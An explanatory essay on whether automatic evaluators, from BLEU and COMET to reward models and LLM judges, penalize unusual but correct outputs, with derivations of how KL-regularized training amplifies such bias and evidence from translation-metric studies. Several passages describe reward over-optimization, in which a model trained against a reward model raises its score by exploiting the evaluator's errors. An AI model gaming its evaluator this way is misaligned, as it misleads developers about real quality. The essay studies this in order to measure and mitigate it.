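# Do learned evaluators punish novelty? Translation metrics, reward models and LLM judges

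## Learned evaluators and the charge that they punish novelty

An automatic evaluator scores text in place of a person. Developers of translation software have relied on them since the early 2000s, because human raters can take months to do what a program does in seconds. Chatbot developers now use them too, often to decide which outputs a language model learns to produce. A recurring complaint is that they mark down text that is correct but unusual.

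Translation is the simplest case. Suppose a professional translator renders a sentence from a Chinese newspaper as "The economy of East Asia grew last year." This is the reference, a human-made answer with which an evaluator compares an output. One machine system produces "The economy of East Asia expanded last year." Another produces "The East Asian economy grew last year." Both are correct, but BLEU, the best-known evaluator in machine translation, gives the first 0.59 out of 1 and the second 0. The two outputs have almost the same share of single words in common with the reference (seven of eight and six of seven). However, the first also has a run of five words in common with it, while the second has no run of four, which by itself makes the score zero in BLEU's plain form.

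Papineni, Roukos and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a footnote to *BLEU*, the 2002 paper that introduced the metric. They conceded that "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference reads "economy of East Asia", but answered that BLEU need only match human judgment on average over a whole test set. If several translators with different styles supply the references, and every system is scored the same way, the effect should cancel out between systems. That defense works as long as all systems depart from the references about equally often and in no particular direction. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that they do. Translated text tends to keep traces of the source language's word order, so references written that way favor machine output with the same traces and penalize more natural wording.

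### Counting matching words

BLEU is a word-overlap metric, with a scoring rule that people wrote by hand. It works on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and calls that share *p*. (Repeats earn nothing extra: an output consisting of "the" seven times scores 2/7 on single words if no reference contains more than two.) It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP:

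BLEU = BP × exp[ ¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) ]

BP is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, a 2006 critique by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, includes a machine translation that is missing a verb: "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It has 18 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks. Against four references it matches 15 of 18 single tokens, 10 of 17 pairs, 5 of 16 triples and 3 of 15 runs of four, so the precisions are .83, .59, .31 and .20. Their logarithms are −0.18, −0.53, −1.16 and −1.61, which average −0.87, and exp(−0.87) is 0.42. One of the references also has 18 tokens, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 and the score stays at 0.42.

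The word "taken" added nothing to the score here, because the references have "led" and "escorted". Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" without lowering the score. BLEU treats a correct word that no reference contains the same as a wrong word. This rule produces two opposite errors. A false rejection is a low score, or a verdict of "wrong", for a good or correct output. A false acceptance is a high score for a bad output. BLEU can also produce false acceptances, since the broken sentence about the plane has at least 40,320 reorderings that score about the same. Later comparisons with human judges showed how much both errors matter in practice.

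### Evaluators that learn their scoring rule

One early fix was to compare meanings instead of exact wording. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) noted in *BERTScore* that BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars". Their metric matches words using numerical representations from BERT, a language model that places words with similar uses close together. People still wrote the rule for combining these similarities into a score.

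Developers of a learned evaluator fit its scoring rule to data, such as human ratings. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained BERT to take a reference and a candidate sentence together and predict the rating that people had given the pair. The largest public collection held only about 260,000 ratings, all on news text, according to Sellam and Parikh (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*. So the developers first trained the model on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences, many of which a translation program had turned into French or German and back. This taught the metric that different words can have the same meaning, at least for the rewordings that a translation program tends to produce.

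COMET, introduced the same year by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), also takes the source sentence as input. One version predicts human ratings. Another is trained on ranked pairs to place the better translation closer than the worse one to both the source and the reference. CometKiwi scores translations without a reference, though Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) found that references still helped during training. Without a reference, a translation has no fixed wording to depart from, but it can still be unusual relative to the ratings used to train the metric or to the underlying language model. Here, an atypical output is one unlike most of those that an evaluator's references, training data or underlying language model would make probable.

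A chatbot's answer to an open question rarely has a reference, and two further evaluators fill the gap. A reward model gives each output a score after training on preferences, usually records of which of two answers a person (or another AI system) chose. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(B) − r(A)])

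If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time; with equal scores it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. It needs no rating data of its own and scores by whatever standards it learned in earlier training. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) group reward models and LLM judges together, as "discriminative" and "generative" judges.

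Researchers on translation metrics and researchers on reward models mostly ignore one another, although both build programs that take a text and return a measure of its quality. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, counted citations and found that fewer than 10% crossed between the fields. Still, their methods overlap. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, trained a translation metric with the Bradley-Terry formula and used it as a reward model. Two decades of experience with translation metrics are therefore relevant to the newer evaluators.

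### The charge, stated exactly

The charge is that when two outputs for the same task are equally good, a learned evaluator tends to give the less typical one the lower score.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, wrote this as an equation:

score = true quality + α × log-probability of the text + noise

The log-probability comes from a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained on instructions or preferences. If α is zero, predictability has no effect of its own. A positive α indicates typicality bias, a preference for predictable text that remains when quality is held fixed.

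The usual measure of predictability is surprise, the average negative log-probability per token that a language model assigns to a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, surprise is 0.69; at one tenth, it is 2.30. Perplexity, a common alternative, is the exponential of surprise, so here it would be 2 and 10. Suppose two equally good answers have these surprise values and α is 0.5 per unit of surprise. Their scores then differ by 0.8, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the evaluator prefers the more predictable answer with probability 69%, compared with 50% for an unbiased evaluator.

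Surprise is a rough proxy for novelty. Misspellings raise it, as fresh metaphors do, while a new idea in textbook prose may hardly raise it at all. Surprise is also easy to mismeasure. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) at first scored stories without their prompts, and a one-word story, "Silence", scored 6.2 per token because the model had no context from which to predict the word. They fixed this by putting the prompt before the story.

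### Noise, length and real defects

Much of the evidence people cite to show that learned evaluators punish novelty supports other claims. One is that evaluators are noisy, which is true, partly because the human ratings are inconsistent. Tan and Monz report that agreement between human annotators on careful translation ratings typically ranges from 0.2 to 0.45, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But random noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, so it averages out over enough outputs, while a bias against atypical outputs does not.

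An evaluator may also misunderstand an unusual text, which can be hard to classify as error or bias. For example, a judge asked what someone meant by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there" may choose the answer that the speaker tried to start a conversation, because that matches the familiar idiom about breaking the ice. *OffsetBias* (2024) calls this pattern "familiar knowledge bias". Zhou and colleagues classify it as error and reserve "bias" for cases where an irrelevant trait changes the score while quality stays the same. The distinction affects the remedy. A more capable evaluator should misread less, but there is no comparable reason to think it would lose a preference for the predictable.

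Apart from any bias against novelty, LLM judges tend to favor longer answers and attractive formatting, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models also favor longer answers. Chatbot answers are often long and full of headings, so a short, plain answer is also atypical, and its low score could come from either its length or its atypicality. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models and found no length bias in one of them, Skywork, so a tester can't assume that every evaluator favors longer answers.

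Unusual outputs may also deserve their low scores. Developers can make a language model's writing less predictable by raising its sampling temperature, a setting that lets through less probable words. According to research that Nik Khah and Bahreini review, this makes the text only slightly more novel to readers and increases incoherence more. An evaluator that gives unusual text lower scores on average may be right, so a negative correlation between surprise and score does not by itself prove a bias against novelty. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) makes the converse point that a text's familiarity to a judge may also reflect quality that the judge rewards in its own right.

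### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test therefore has to hold quality fixed, as measured by something other than the evaluator being tested. It must also control for length, formatting and the order in which a judge sees the two outputs. Nik Khah and Bahreini first checked whether each judge could tell a story from a shuffled version of its words. They then presented each pair of stories in both orders, averaged the results, and estimated how much a judge's choice changed with the difference in surprise when length was held constant. But the two stories in each pair came from different training stages of a model, so they could differ in quality. A follow-up designed to remove this problem failed because the changes that made stories less predictable also broke too many of them.

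Human ratings are the obvious way to hold quality constant, but they are imperfect. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher rating for helpfulness. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, since the more typical one may also be clearer. And if the raters themselves favor familiar text, an evaluator can agree with them perfectly and still have the same bias.

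The same difficulty affects meta-evaluation, the testing of evaluators, which usually means comparing their scores with human judgments. Researchers report system-level agreement, which is how closely the evaluator and people agree in ranking whole systems, and segment-level agreement, which is how closely they agree in ranking single outputs. Either can be high even if the evaluator underrates a rare kind of output, because rare outputs have little effect on an average. Meta-evaluation is more reliable when correctness can be established by something other than opinion, as with a computer-checked proof, a program that passes its tests, or a rewording that demonstrably keeps the meaning.

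### When the scores train a system

If an evaluator's scores are only reported, a false rejection can lower a system's ranking, but anyone can still read the outputs. Once the scores are used to train the system, a false rejection also makes the model less likely to write anything similar again, so later rounds contain fewer such outputs for anyone to notice.

Zhang and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for a common form of training, in which the developer maximizes the evaluator's score minus a KL penalty. The penalty charges the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a fixed model, here the base model, and a number β sets its strength. At the optimum, the probability of an output is proportional to

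(base-model probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the second factor is the same, so only the exponent matters. With no bias, γ is 1, and an answer that was ten times as probable as another stays ten times as probable. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio becomes a hundred to one. Even a small bias can have this effect when β is small, meaning that developers let the score strongly influence the model. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real runs usually stop before reaching it.

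Over-optimization, which means raising an evaluator's score past the point where real quality rises with it, is a broader problem than typicality bias because any flaw in an evaluator can cause it. With typicality bias, every answer the model still writes may be good, but it stops writing others that are equally good. Papineni and his colleagues expected BLEU's penalty on unusual phrasing to cancel out when different systems were compared. That defense doesn't apply to training, which compares a single model's outputs with one another, so the penalty affects which of them the model learns to repeat.

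## Why an evaluator trained on examples may underrate unusual work

An evaluator can underrate unusual work even if its code has no bugs. Its references may cover too few of the correct answers, or its training data may contain too few unusual answers to show which of those are good. It may also have learned a preference for probable text, either from the language model it is built on or from the people who rated its training examples. These explanations rest on different assumptions and predict partly different errors.

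### How many correct translations a sentence has

Reference translations were the first suspected cause of this problem. *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) measured how many correct translations a handful of references represents. Annotators typed alternative English translations for each phrase in 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Software then joined these alternatives into networks in which every path is a complete translation. In one network, "the approval rate", "the approval level" and "the level of approval" can each come before "was close to zero", "was practically zero" or "was about equal to zero", which makes nine sentences. After the researchers merged the work of all annotators, the median Arabic sentence had about 210 billion translations and the median Chinese sentence about 850 billion. The totals are this large because the options multiply. Eleven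 places in a sentence with ten options each would give 100 billion combinations.

The counts are rough because annotators who saw three extra human translations built much larger networks than those who saw only one, and because some paths are bad English. The networks also missed a lot. A professional translation that the annotators had not seen needed edits amounting to 19% of its length to match the nearest path for Arabic, and 34% for Chinese. About half of those edits were minor, such as an optional "the". Adding a third annotator changed the distances by at most one percentage point, so the annotators largely thought of the same alternatives, while other translators found different ones.

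Unusual translations are at a disadvantage because translators choose some correct wordings far more often than others, not simply because there are so many correct answers. If half of all translators would use a certain phrase, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four independent references will contain it. For an equally correct phrase that one translator in twenty would use, the chance is 19%.

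Dreyer and Marcu also compared how well different evaluators separate human from machine translations, with all scores on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst). For Arabic, human judges gave the machine translations 50 and the human ones 5, a tenfold difference. BLEU with three references gave them 57 and 41. HyTER, which counts the edits needed to reach the nearest of the billions of references in its network, gave them 34 and 18. So even with that many references, HyTER recovered only a small part of the difference people saw.

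This explanation fully applies only to evaluators that reward closeness to a reference. Learned evaluators depend less on exact wording, but the ratings they learn from also cover only a sample of text, in which unusual text is rare.

### Scores that shrink toward the average

When evidence about something is weak, the estimate with the smallest expected error lies close to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Educational testers have a formula for it from 1947, which Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, use to estimate an examinee's true score:

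estimate = (1 − reliability) × average + reliability × observed score

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. When a test's reliability is low, an examinee who scores very high is estimated to be only a little above average, because luck could explain much of the score.

A learned evaluator may do something similar without anyone having written the formula into it. Suppose that outputs have an average quality of 5 out of 10. For familiar outputs the evaluator has seen many comparable examples, and the weight on the true signal is 0.8. For unusual ones it is 0.3. The expected scores are then:

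| True quality | Score if familiar | Score if unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

An unusual output that deserves a 9 scores 6.2, below the 6.6 given to a familiar output that deserves a 7. Even an unusual output that deserves a 10 would score only 6.5. But an unusual output that deserves a 1 scores 3.8, while a familiar one scores 1.8. Shrinkage pulls the scores of unusual work toward the middle, so the evaluator wrongly rejects some good outputs and wrongly accepts some bad ones. A typicality bias like the one Zhang and colleagues describe would instead lower the scores of unusual outputs by the same amount at every level of quality. A tester can tell the two patterns apart by using good and bad examples of both familiar and unusual work.

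The example assumes that the evaluator shrinks all scores toward one average. If it has learned that unusual outputs average only 4, it will shrink their scores toward 4, and its score for the unusual output that deserves a 9 drops to 5.5. This may still minimize the evaluator's error over all outputs, since most of the unusual ones are worse.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that neural networks often behave this way. As test inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved toward the best single answer a network could give without looking at the input. For example, as the researchers rotated images of handwritten digits, the predictions of a network trained on upright digits moved closer to the overall frequencies of the ten digits. The pattern held across eight datasets. The researchers traced it to the networks'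 inner layers, which respond strongly to features common in training. An unfamiliar input has fewer of these features, so its signal fades from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which come close to the average answer.

This may not carry over to reward models. Only one of the datasets was text, and none had pairs of answers. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula learns only from differences between scores, so if it gave every answer the same score, its predictions would be equally bad whether that score was 0 or 100. The training objective therefore doesn't determine what score unfamiliar answers should drift towards. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that some networks instead extend their last trend in a straight line,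 to ever more extreme values. It describes the drift to the average as more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion.

There is direct evidence that reward models judge unfamiliar answers less reliably. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected answers that language models wrote while being trained against a reward model. They called an answer unsupported if it contained any token that they estimated would not occur at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a much stronger one on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The lower agreement is consistent with shrinkage, but equally consistent with large errors in both directions. The unsupported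 answers also came from models being trained to raise their scores, so they probably include more overrated answers than an ordinary sample of unusual writing would.

### What the underlying language model contributes

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network learned to predict text, and it carries information about how probable a text is. Some of that information may affect the score. This would cause false rejections only if preference training failed to remove the effect and the effect came from probability itself, which is hard to separate from other things the model has learned.

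Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the best evidence that reward models keep biases from the language models they are built on. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabulary as an answer. A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on instructions.

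The researchers then trained their own reward models to see if more data would remove the difference. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With roughly 100,000 pairs or more from another dataset, the gap mostly disappeared, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both even then. Another team's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method is designed to preserve the model's ability to generate text.

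These results show that scores can inherit a language model's leanings, but they don't show a general preference for predictable text. Gemma may give "Love" a high probability and a high reward because it has learned to associate the word with good things, in which case the probability didn't cause the reward. One-word answers also provide little evidence about how a long proof or story would be scored. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), which studied how small changes to the opening of a query shift a reward model's preferences, suggests that inheritance can be limited. Each language model had its own pattern of preferences before reward training, but the patterns converged afterwards, and the remaining biases seemed to come mainly from the training itself. How much a reward model inherits probably depends on the trait and how much information the preference data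 contains about it.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The training data may already contain the bias. Zhang and colleagues argue this from well-known findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process, and to examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. If raters bring these habits to chatbot answers, they will favor conventional wording among answers of equal quality.

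More ratings of the same kind should reduce shrinkage, and in Christian and colleagues' experiments they reduced the inherited leanings. But they would not correct a bias in the raters' taste, which the evaluator would only learn more exactly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias.

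The argument assumes that raters favor familiar text more than its clarity or accuracy justifies, and that a base model's probabilities fairly measure what people find familiar. But a specialist who has read hundreds of papers in one field will find some texts familiar that a general language model rates as improbable, and may be tired of the phrases it rates as most probable.

### How training amplifies a small preference

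Zhang and colleagues' formula for the effect on a trained model can be derived in a few lines. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) for the base model's probability, and r(y) for the evaluator's score. Training with a KL penalty of weight β tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average score, and the second is the KL penalty. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one answer means lowering another. At the maximum, no small transfer of probability between two answers can improve the total. This is only possible if r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] has the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

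π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp[r(y) / β]

where ∝ means "proportional to". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that there is only one such maximum. Now suppose the score consists of the true value v(y) plus a bonus for predictability, α log π_ref(y). The exponential of (α/β) log π_ref(y) is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp[v(y) / β], with γ = 1 + α/β

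Zhang and colleagues let the noise term in their equation depend only on the prompt, so it is the same for all answers and drops out. Noise that varied between answers would stay in the formula.

A base model might give three equally good jokes probabilities of .5, .3 and .2. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives .25, .09 and .04, and dividing each by their total, .38, gives about .66, .24 and .11. Two people who ask for a joke now get the same one 50% of the time, up from 38%. If the developer halves β, γ becomes 3 and the probabilities are .78, .17 and .05. The model then produces the third joke a quarter as often as the base model did, even though the evaluator never rated it as bad.

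### Where the formula stops being reliable

The example assumed that the jokes were equally good. If the third is better than the first, it becomes more probable once its quality advantage exceeds (α + β) × ln(.5/.2), or 0.92 × (α + β). With α and β both at 0.1, an advantage of about 0.18 is enough, compared with 0.09 if the evaluator had no bias. On a mathematics problem where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the bias would hardly affect the choice between a correct and a wrong answer, though it could still determine which of several correct solutions the model writes. The argument is therefore strongest where many answers are nearly tied in quality, as with stories and jokes. Zhang and colleagues say that approximate ties are sufficient.

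A model can also lose variety without any typicality bias. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and points out that small differences in score become exponential differences in probability. If β is 0.001, a score advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. So a model that keeps repeating itself may be responding to tiny, even accidental, differences in score. The formula leaves every answer some probability, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* takes to mean that the model can't collapse onto a few answers, but an answer with a one-in-a-billion probability will practically never be seen. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that an unbiased evaluator doesn't help, because when a rare correct answer and a familiar one have the same score, no value of β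 makes the rare one more common relative to the familiar one.

A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α, roughly 0.6, is based on a different quantity from the one in their theorem. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the theorem uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all tokens. For a 200-token answer, the sum is 200 times the average.

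Suppose two equally good answers of that length have surprise values of 1.0 and 1.1 per token, and β is 0.1. Inserting 0.6 directly into the formula gives γ = 7, and the bias multiplies the odds in favor of the more predictable answer by about 10^52. But if raters respond to the average per token, as the estimate assumes, the two scores differ by only 0.06, the correct γ is 1.03, and the bias multiplies the odds by 1.8.

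The whole-answer version is also an implausible description of raters. As *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, the probability of a response falls exponentially with its length. With α at 0.6 and a surprise of 1 per token, an extra paragraph of 100 tokens would lower an answer's score by 60 points, and each point changes the odds of winning a comparison by a factor of 2.7. Raters would therefore almost always choose the shortest answer, whereas many evaluators have been found to favor longer ones.

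The exponent also depends on how developers compute the KL penalty. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) shows that the penalty gets stronger as answers get longer if it is summed over tokens, but not if it is averaged. If a developer averages the penalty too, the factor of 200 cancels for answers of equal length, and γ is 7. But the weight on true quality rises by the same factor, so a slightly better answer can still overcome the bias. When answers vary in length, no single exponent describes the result.

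Finally, α and β must be on the same scale. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that two reward models can agree on every ranking and still produce different trained models because one spreads its scores more widely. An α estimated from people's choices is in the units of the Bradley-Terry formula, and a given reward model may use different units. The derivation does establish that, among equally good answers of equal length, any positive α shifts probability toward those the base model already favored. Researchers have to measure how large the shift is in a real system.

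### The price of caution

Developers have good reason to distrust high scores for unfamiliar outputs, since a system that searches for high scores will find the evaluator's mistakes. The KL penalty is the most common safeguard, but it penalizes improbable outputs even when they are good.

Another safeguard is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests two ways of doing this. One uses the lowest score from any of the models. The other takes the average score and subtracts a multiple λ of the variance, a measure of how much the models disagree. Suppose four of five models give an unusual answer a 9 and the fifth gives it a 4, while all five give a familiar answer a 7. The unusual answer wins on the plain average, 8 to 7, but loses on the lowest score, 4 to 7.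 Its variance is 4, so with λ at 0.5 it also loses by the second method, 6 to 7. The same scores could arise because the answer deserves a 4 and four models overrated it, or because it deserves a 9 and one model underrated it. Both methods reject it either way, which prevents a false acceptance in the first case but causes a false rejection in the second.

In simulations, both rules worked well on average. Combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, they prevented over-optimization with no notable loss of performance. The penalty alone had to be 20 times as large to do this, and it reduced performance considerably. But Coste and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model, which may have had the same preference for familiar text. The models in each ensemble also started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in random details of training. A preference they all inherited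 would not make them disagree, so the variance would not reveal it.

Other methods penalize unfamiliarity directly. Dai and colleagues assign the lowest possible value to any token that their estimate of the reward model's training data rules out. This blocks unfamiliar outputs that exploit the reward model, but it also blocks every good answer that needs such a token. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the evaluator picks one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) limits how far the selected answers may depart from the model's usual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this limit rejects answers that are slightly unfamiliar but better.

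Their own method measures how unfamiliar each answer is, separately from its reward. They train a small network on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a text. The larger the network's error on a text, the more atypical the text probably is, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward. On grade-school mathematics problems with 512 candidate answers each, the reward model picked a correct answer 71.5% of the time on its own and 81.1% with the penalty. Simply picking the most typical answer gave 80.3%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, picking the most typical answer did best by a wide margin, at 22.1% compared with 1.7% for the reward model alone.

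This is a strong argument for caution, at least with a small language model whose oddest answers are mostly wrong. However, accuracy counts any correct answer as a success, so it misses the cases where an evaluator chose a correct but ordinary solution over an original one. Those are the cases that matter when asking whether evaluators underrate unusual work.

More caution also doesn't always mean fewer false acceptances. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models trained with KL penalties of different strengths. Models with stronger penalties wrote answers closer to the reward models' training data, as intended, but the reward models were less certain about those answers. The proposed explanation is that the answers were too similar to each other and fell in a narrow region where the reward models happened to disagree.

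The right amount of caution depends on how often surprisingly high scores are deserved. In the example with five reward models, suppose the unusual answer is truly worth either 9 or 4. Picking it over the familiar 7 is better on average only if the chance of a 9 is above 60%. For a weak model the chance may be far lower, so a strict penalty makes sense. As models improve, more of their unusual answers will be good, and a penalty tuned on an earlier model will reject too many good ones.

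## Translation metrics checked against human judgments

Any of these mechanisms could make an evaluator underrate unusual work, but only tests can show whether it does. Translation researchers have been comparing their metrics with human judgments since 2002. Most of their studies aim to find the best metric, and one of these happened to produce the clearest sign of a bias against unusual translations.

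### Seven entries, one of them different

Papineni and colleagues first tested BLEU on five Chinese-to-English systems. As Callison-Burch and colleagues recount, its rankings correlated with those of human judges, and its scores distinguished human translations from machine ones. NIST, the US standards agency, then ran a yearly evaluation that scored new Chinese and Arabic systems using both BLEU and human judges. In the 2005 evaluation of Arabic systems, the entry that the human judges ranked first was sixth by BLEU.

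English speakers who did not see the Arabic text judged the seven entries. Two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5, first for fluency, looking only at the translation, and then for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content it conveyed. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in human scores that BLEU scores account for. Across all seven entries, R² was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency. Without the entry that people liked best, it was 0.87 for adequacy and 0.742 for fluency.

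English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries came from phrase-based statistical systems, which assemble a translation from phrases found in a large collection of translated text. All six systems had learned from the same collection, and most developers had tuned their systems' settings to raise BLEU.

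One test sentence was about an Iranian minister who, according to the reference, "would boycott the conference" because Jordan's king had accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The human-aided entry used "will not attend the conference" and "interfering" instead. Its two judges gave it a 5 and a 4 for both adequacy and fluency. The system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and produced a garbled sentence about the minister's "statements to the conference". It got a 3 and a 2 on both scales. Yet the two translations had similar numbers of matches with the references. The human-aided one matched 24 single words and 12 four-word runs, and the garbled one matched 27 and 10.

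The judges saw a reference translation when they rated adequacy. If anything, this should have lowered their ratings of paraphrases, so the rating method is unlikely to explain why they preferred the human-aided entry.

A single entry is weak evidence, and this one was unusual partly because people had improved it. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore tested Systran, a fully automatic program that translates by hand-written rules, against two statistical systems trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. One was trained on the whole collection, 14 to 15 million words per language, and the other on one sixty-fourth of it, an amount chosen to put its BLEU score slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran did far better than expected from its BLEU score.

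The test sentences also came from the European Parliament, so the statistical systems, unlike Systran, had been trained on the same kind of translation as the references. This gave them an advantage in matching the references' wording that had little to do with quality.

### Too lax as well as too strict

BLEU also failed to penalize some bad translations. The broken sentence about the American plane has 18 tokens, and 10 of its neighboring pairs match a reference. Cutting it at every pair that doesn't match leaves 18 − 10 = 8 blocks, which can go in any order without breaking up a matching run. That gives 8! = 40,320 versions with the same score, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". For some translations by the system that BLEU ranked second in 2005, the number of such versions exceeds 10^73.

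A language model would assign very low probability to nearly all of these scrambled versions, but BLEU doesn't lower their scores. BLEU penalizes departures from the references' words and short phrases but not most other kinds of oddity, so it isn't biased against unusual text in general. Callison-Burch and colleagues add that the number of reorderings that don't lower the score falls as translations get closer to a reference. Better systems therefore leave less room for such scrambling, but BLEU still penalizes a correct paraphrase.

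"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) recommends using BLEU to track changes to one system or compare systems of the same type, but not to compare very different approaches. It also suggests re-examining earlier research that had failed to raise BLEU scores, such as attempts to add grammar to statistical translation. Some of those ideas may have improved translations in ways BLEU could not detect.

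### Why similar systems hide the bias

The 2005 result can be put as a formula. Suppose a metric gives each system

score = quality − b × distance

where *distance* is how far the system's usual phrasing lies from the references, and *b* is the size of the penalty. If all the systems in a test are equally distant, the penalty takes the same amount off every score. A correlation doesn't change when every score drops by the same amount, so it comes out the same whether *b* is zero or enormous.

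Six similar systems could have true qualities of 1 to 6 and receive matching scores of 1 to 6 from a metric, giving an R² of 1. If a seventh system has a quality of 8 but a different style, for which the metric deducts 5 points, it scores 3 and R² falls to 0.39. The metric hasn't changed, but the first six systems gave no information about the penalty.

BLEU's later record fits this pattern. Since 2007, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly competition for metrics, using the systems entered in its translation contest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) notes that BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but its correlation with human scores for English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low in most years up to 2012, possibly because the contest included strong rule-based systems, which tended to get low BLEU scores. By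 2016 few rule-based systems were left, and people mostly preferred the statistical ones anyway. The correlation may have risen partly because most of the systems that BLEU underrated had dropped out.

### What one bad system can do to a correlation

An unusual entry lowered the correlation in 2005, but an outlier can also raise it. Mathur and colleagues found many such cases when they reanalyzed the 2019 competition, in which people had rated translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were outliers. With all 22 included, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with the human scores, close to the 0.99 of YiSi-1 and ESIM, two metrics that use BERT. Without the outliers, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81 and the others' to 0.92 and 0.93. YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source sentence instead of a reference, had correlated at 0.92 only because it gave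 a terrible system a low score, and its correlation fell to −0.01.

Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating a correlation. They drop any system whose human score is much further from the median than is typical. This is sensible when easy cases might inflate a metric's correlation, but it could hide a bias against unusual systems. The human-aided entry of 2005 stood out for its high human scores, and removing it restores the R² of 0.87. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in Gujarati-to-English translation, where most metrics overrated an outlier. Removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and hid the mistake. They conclude that researchers should not report only the correlation without outliers.

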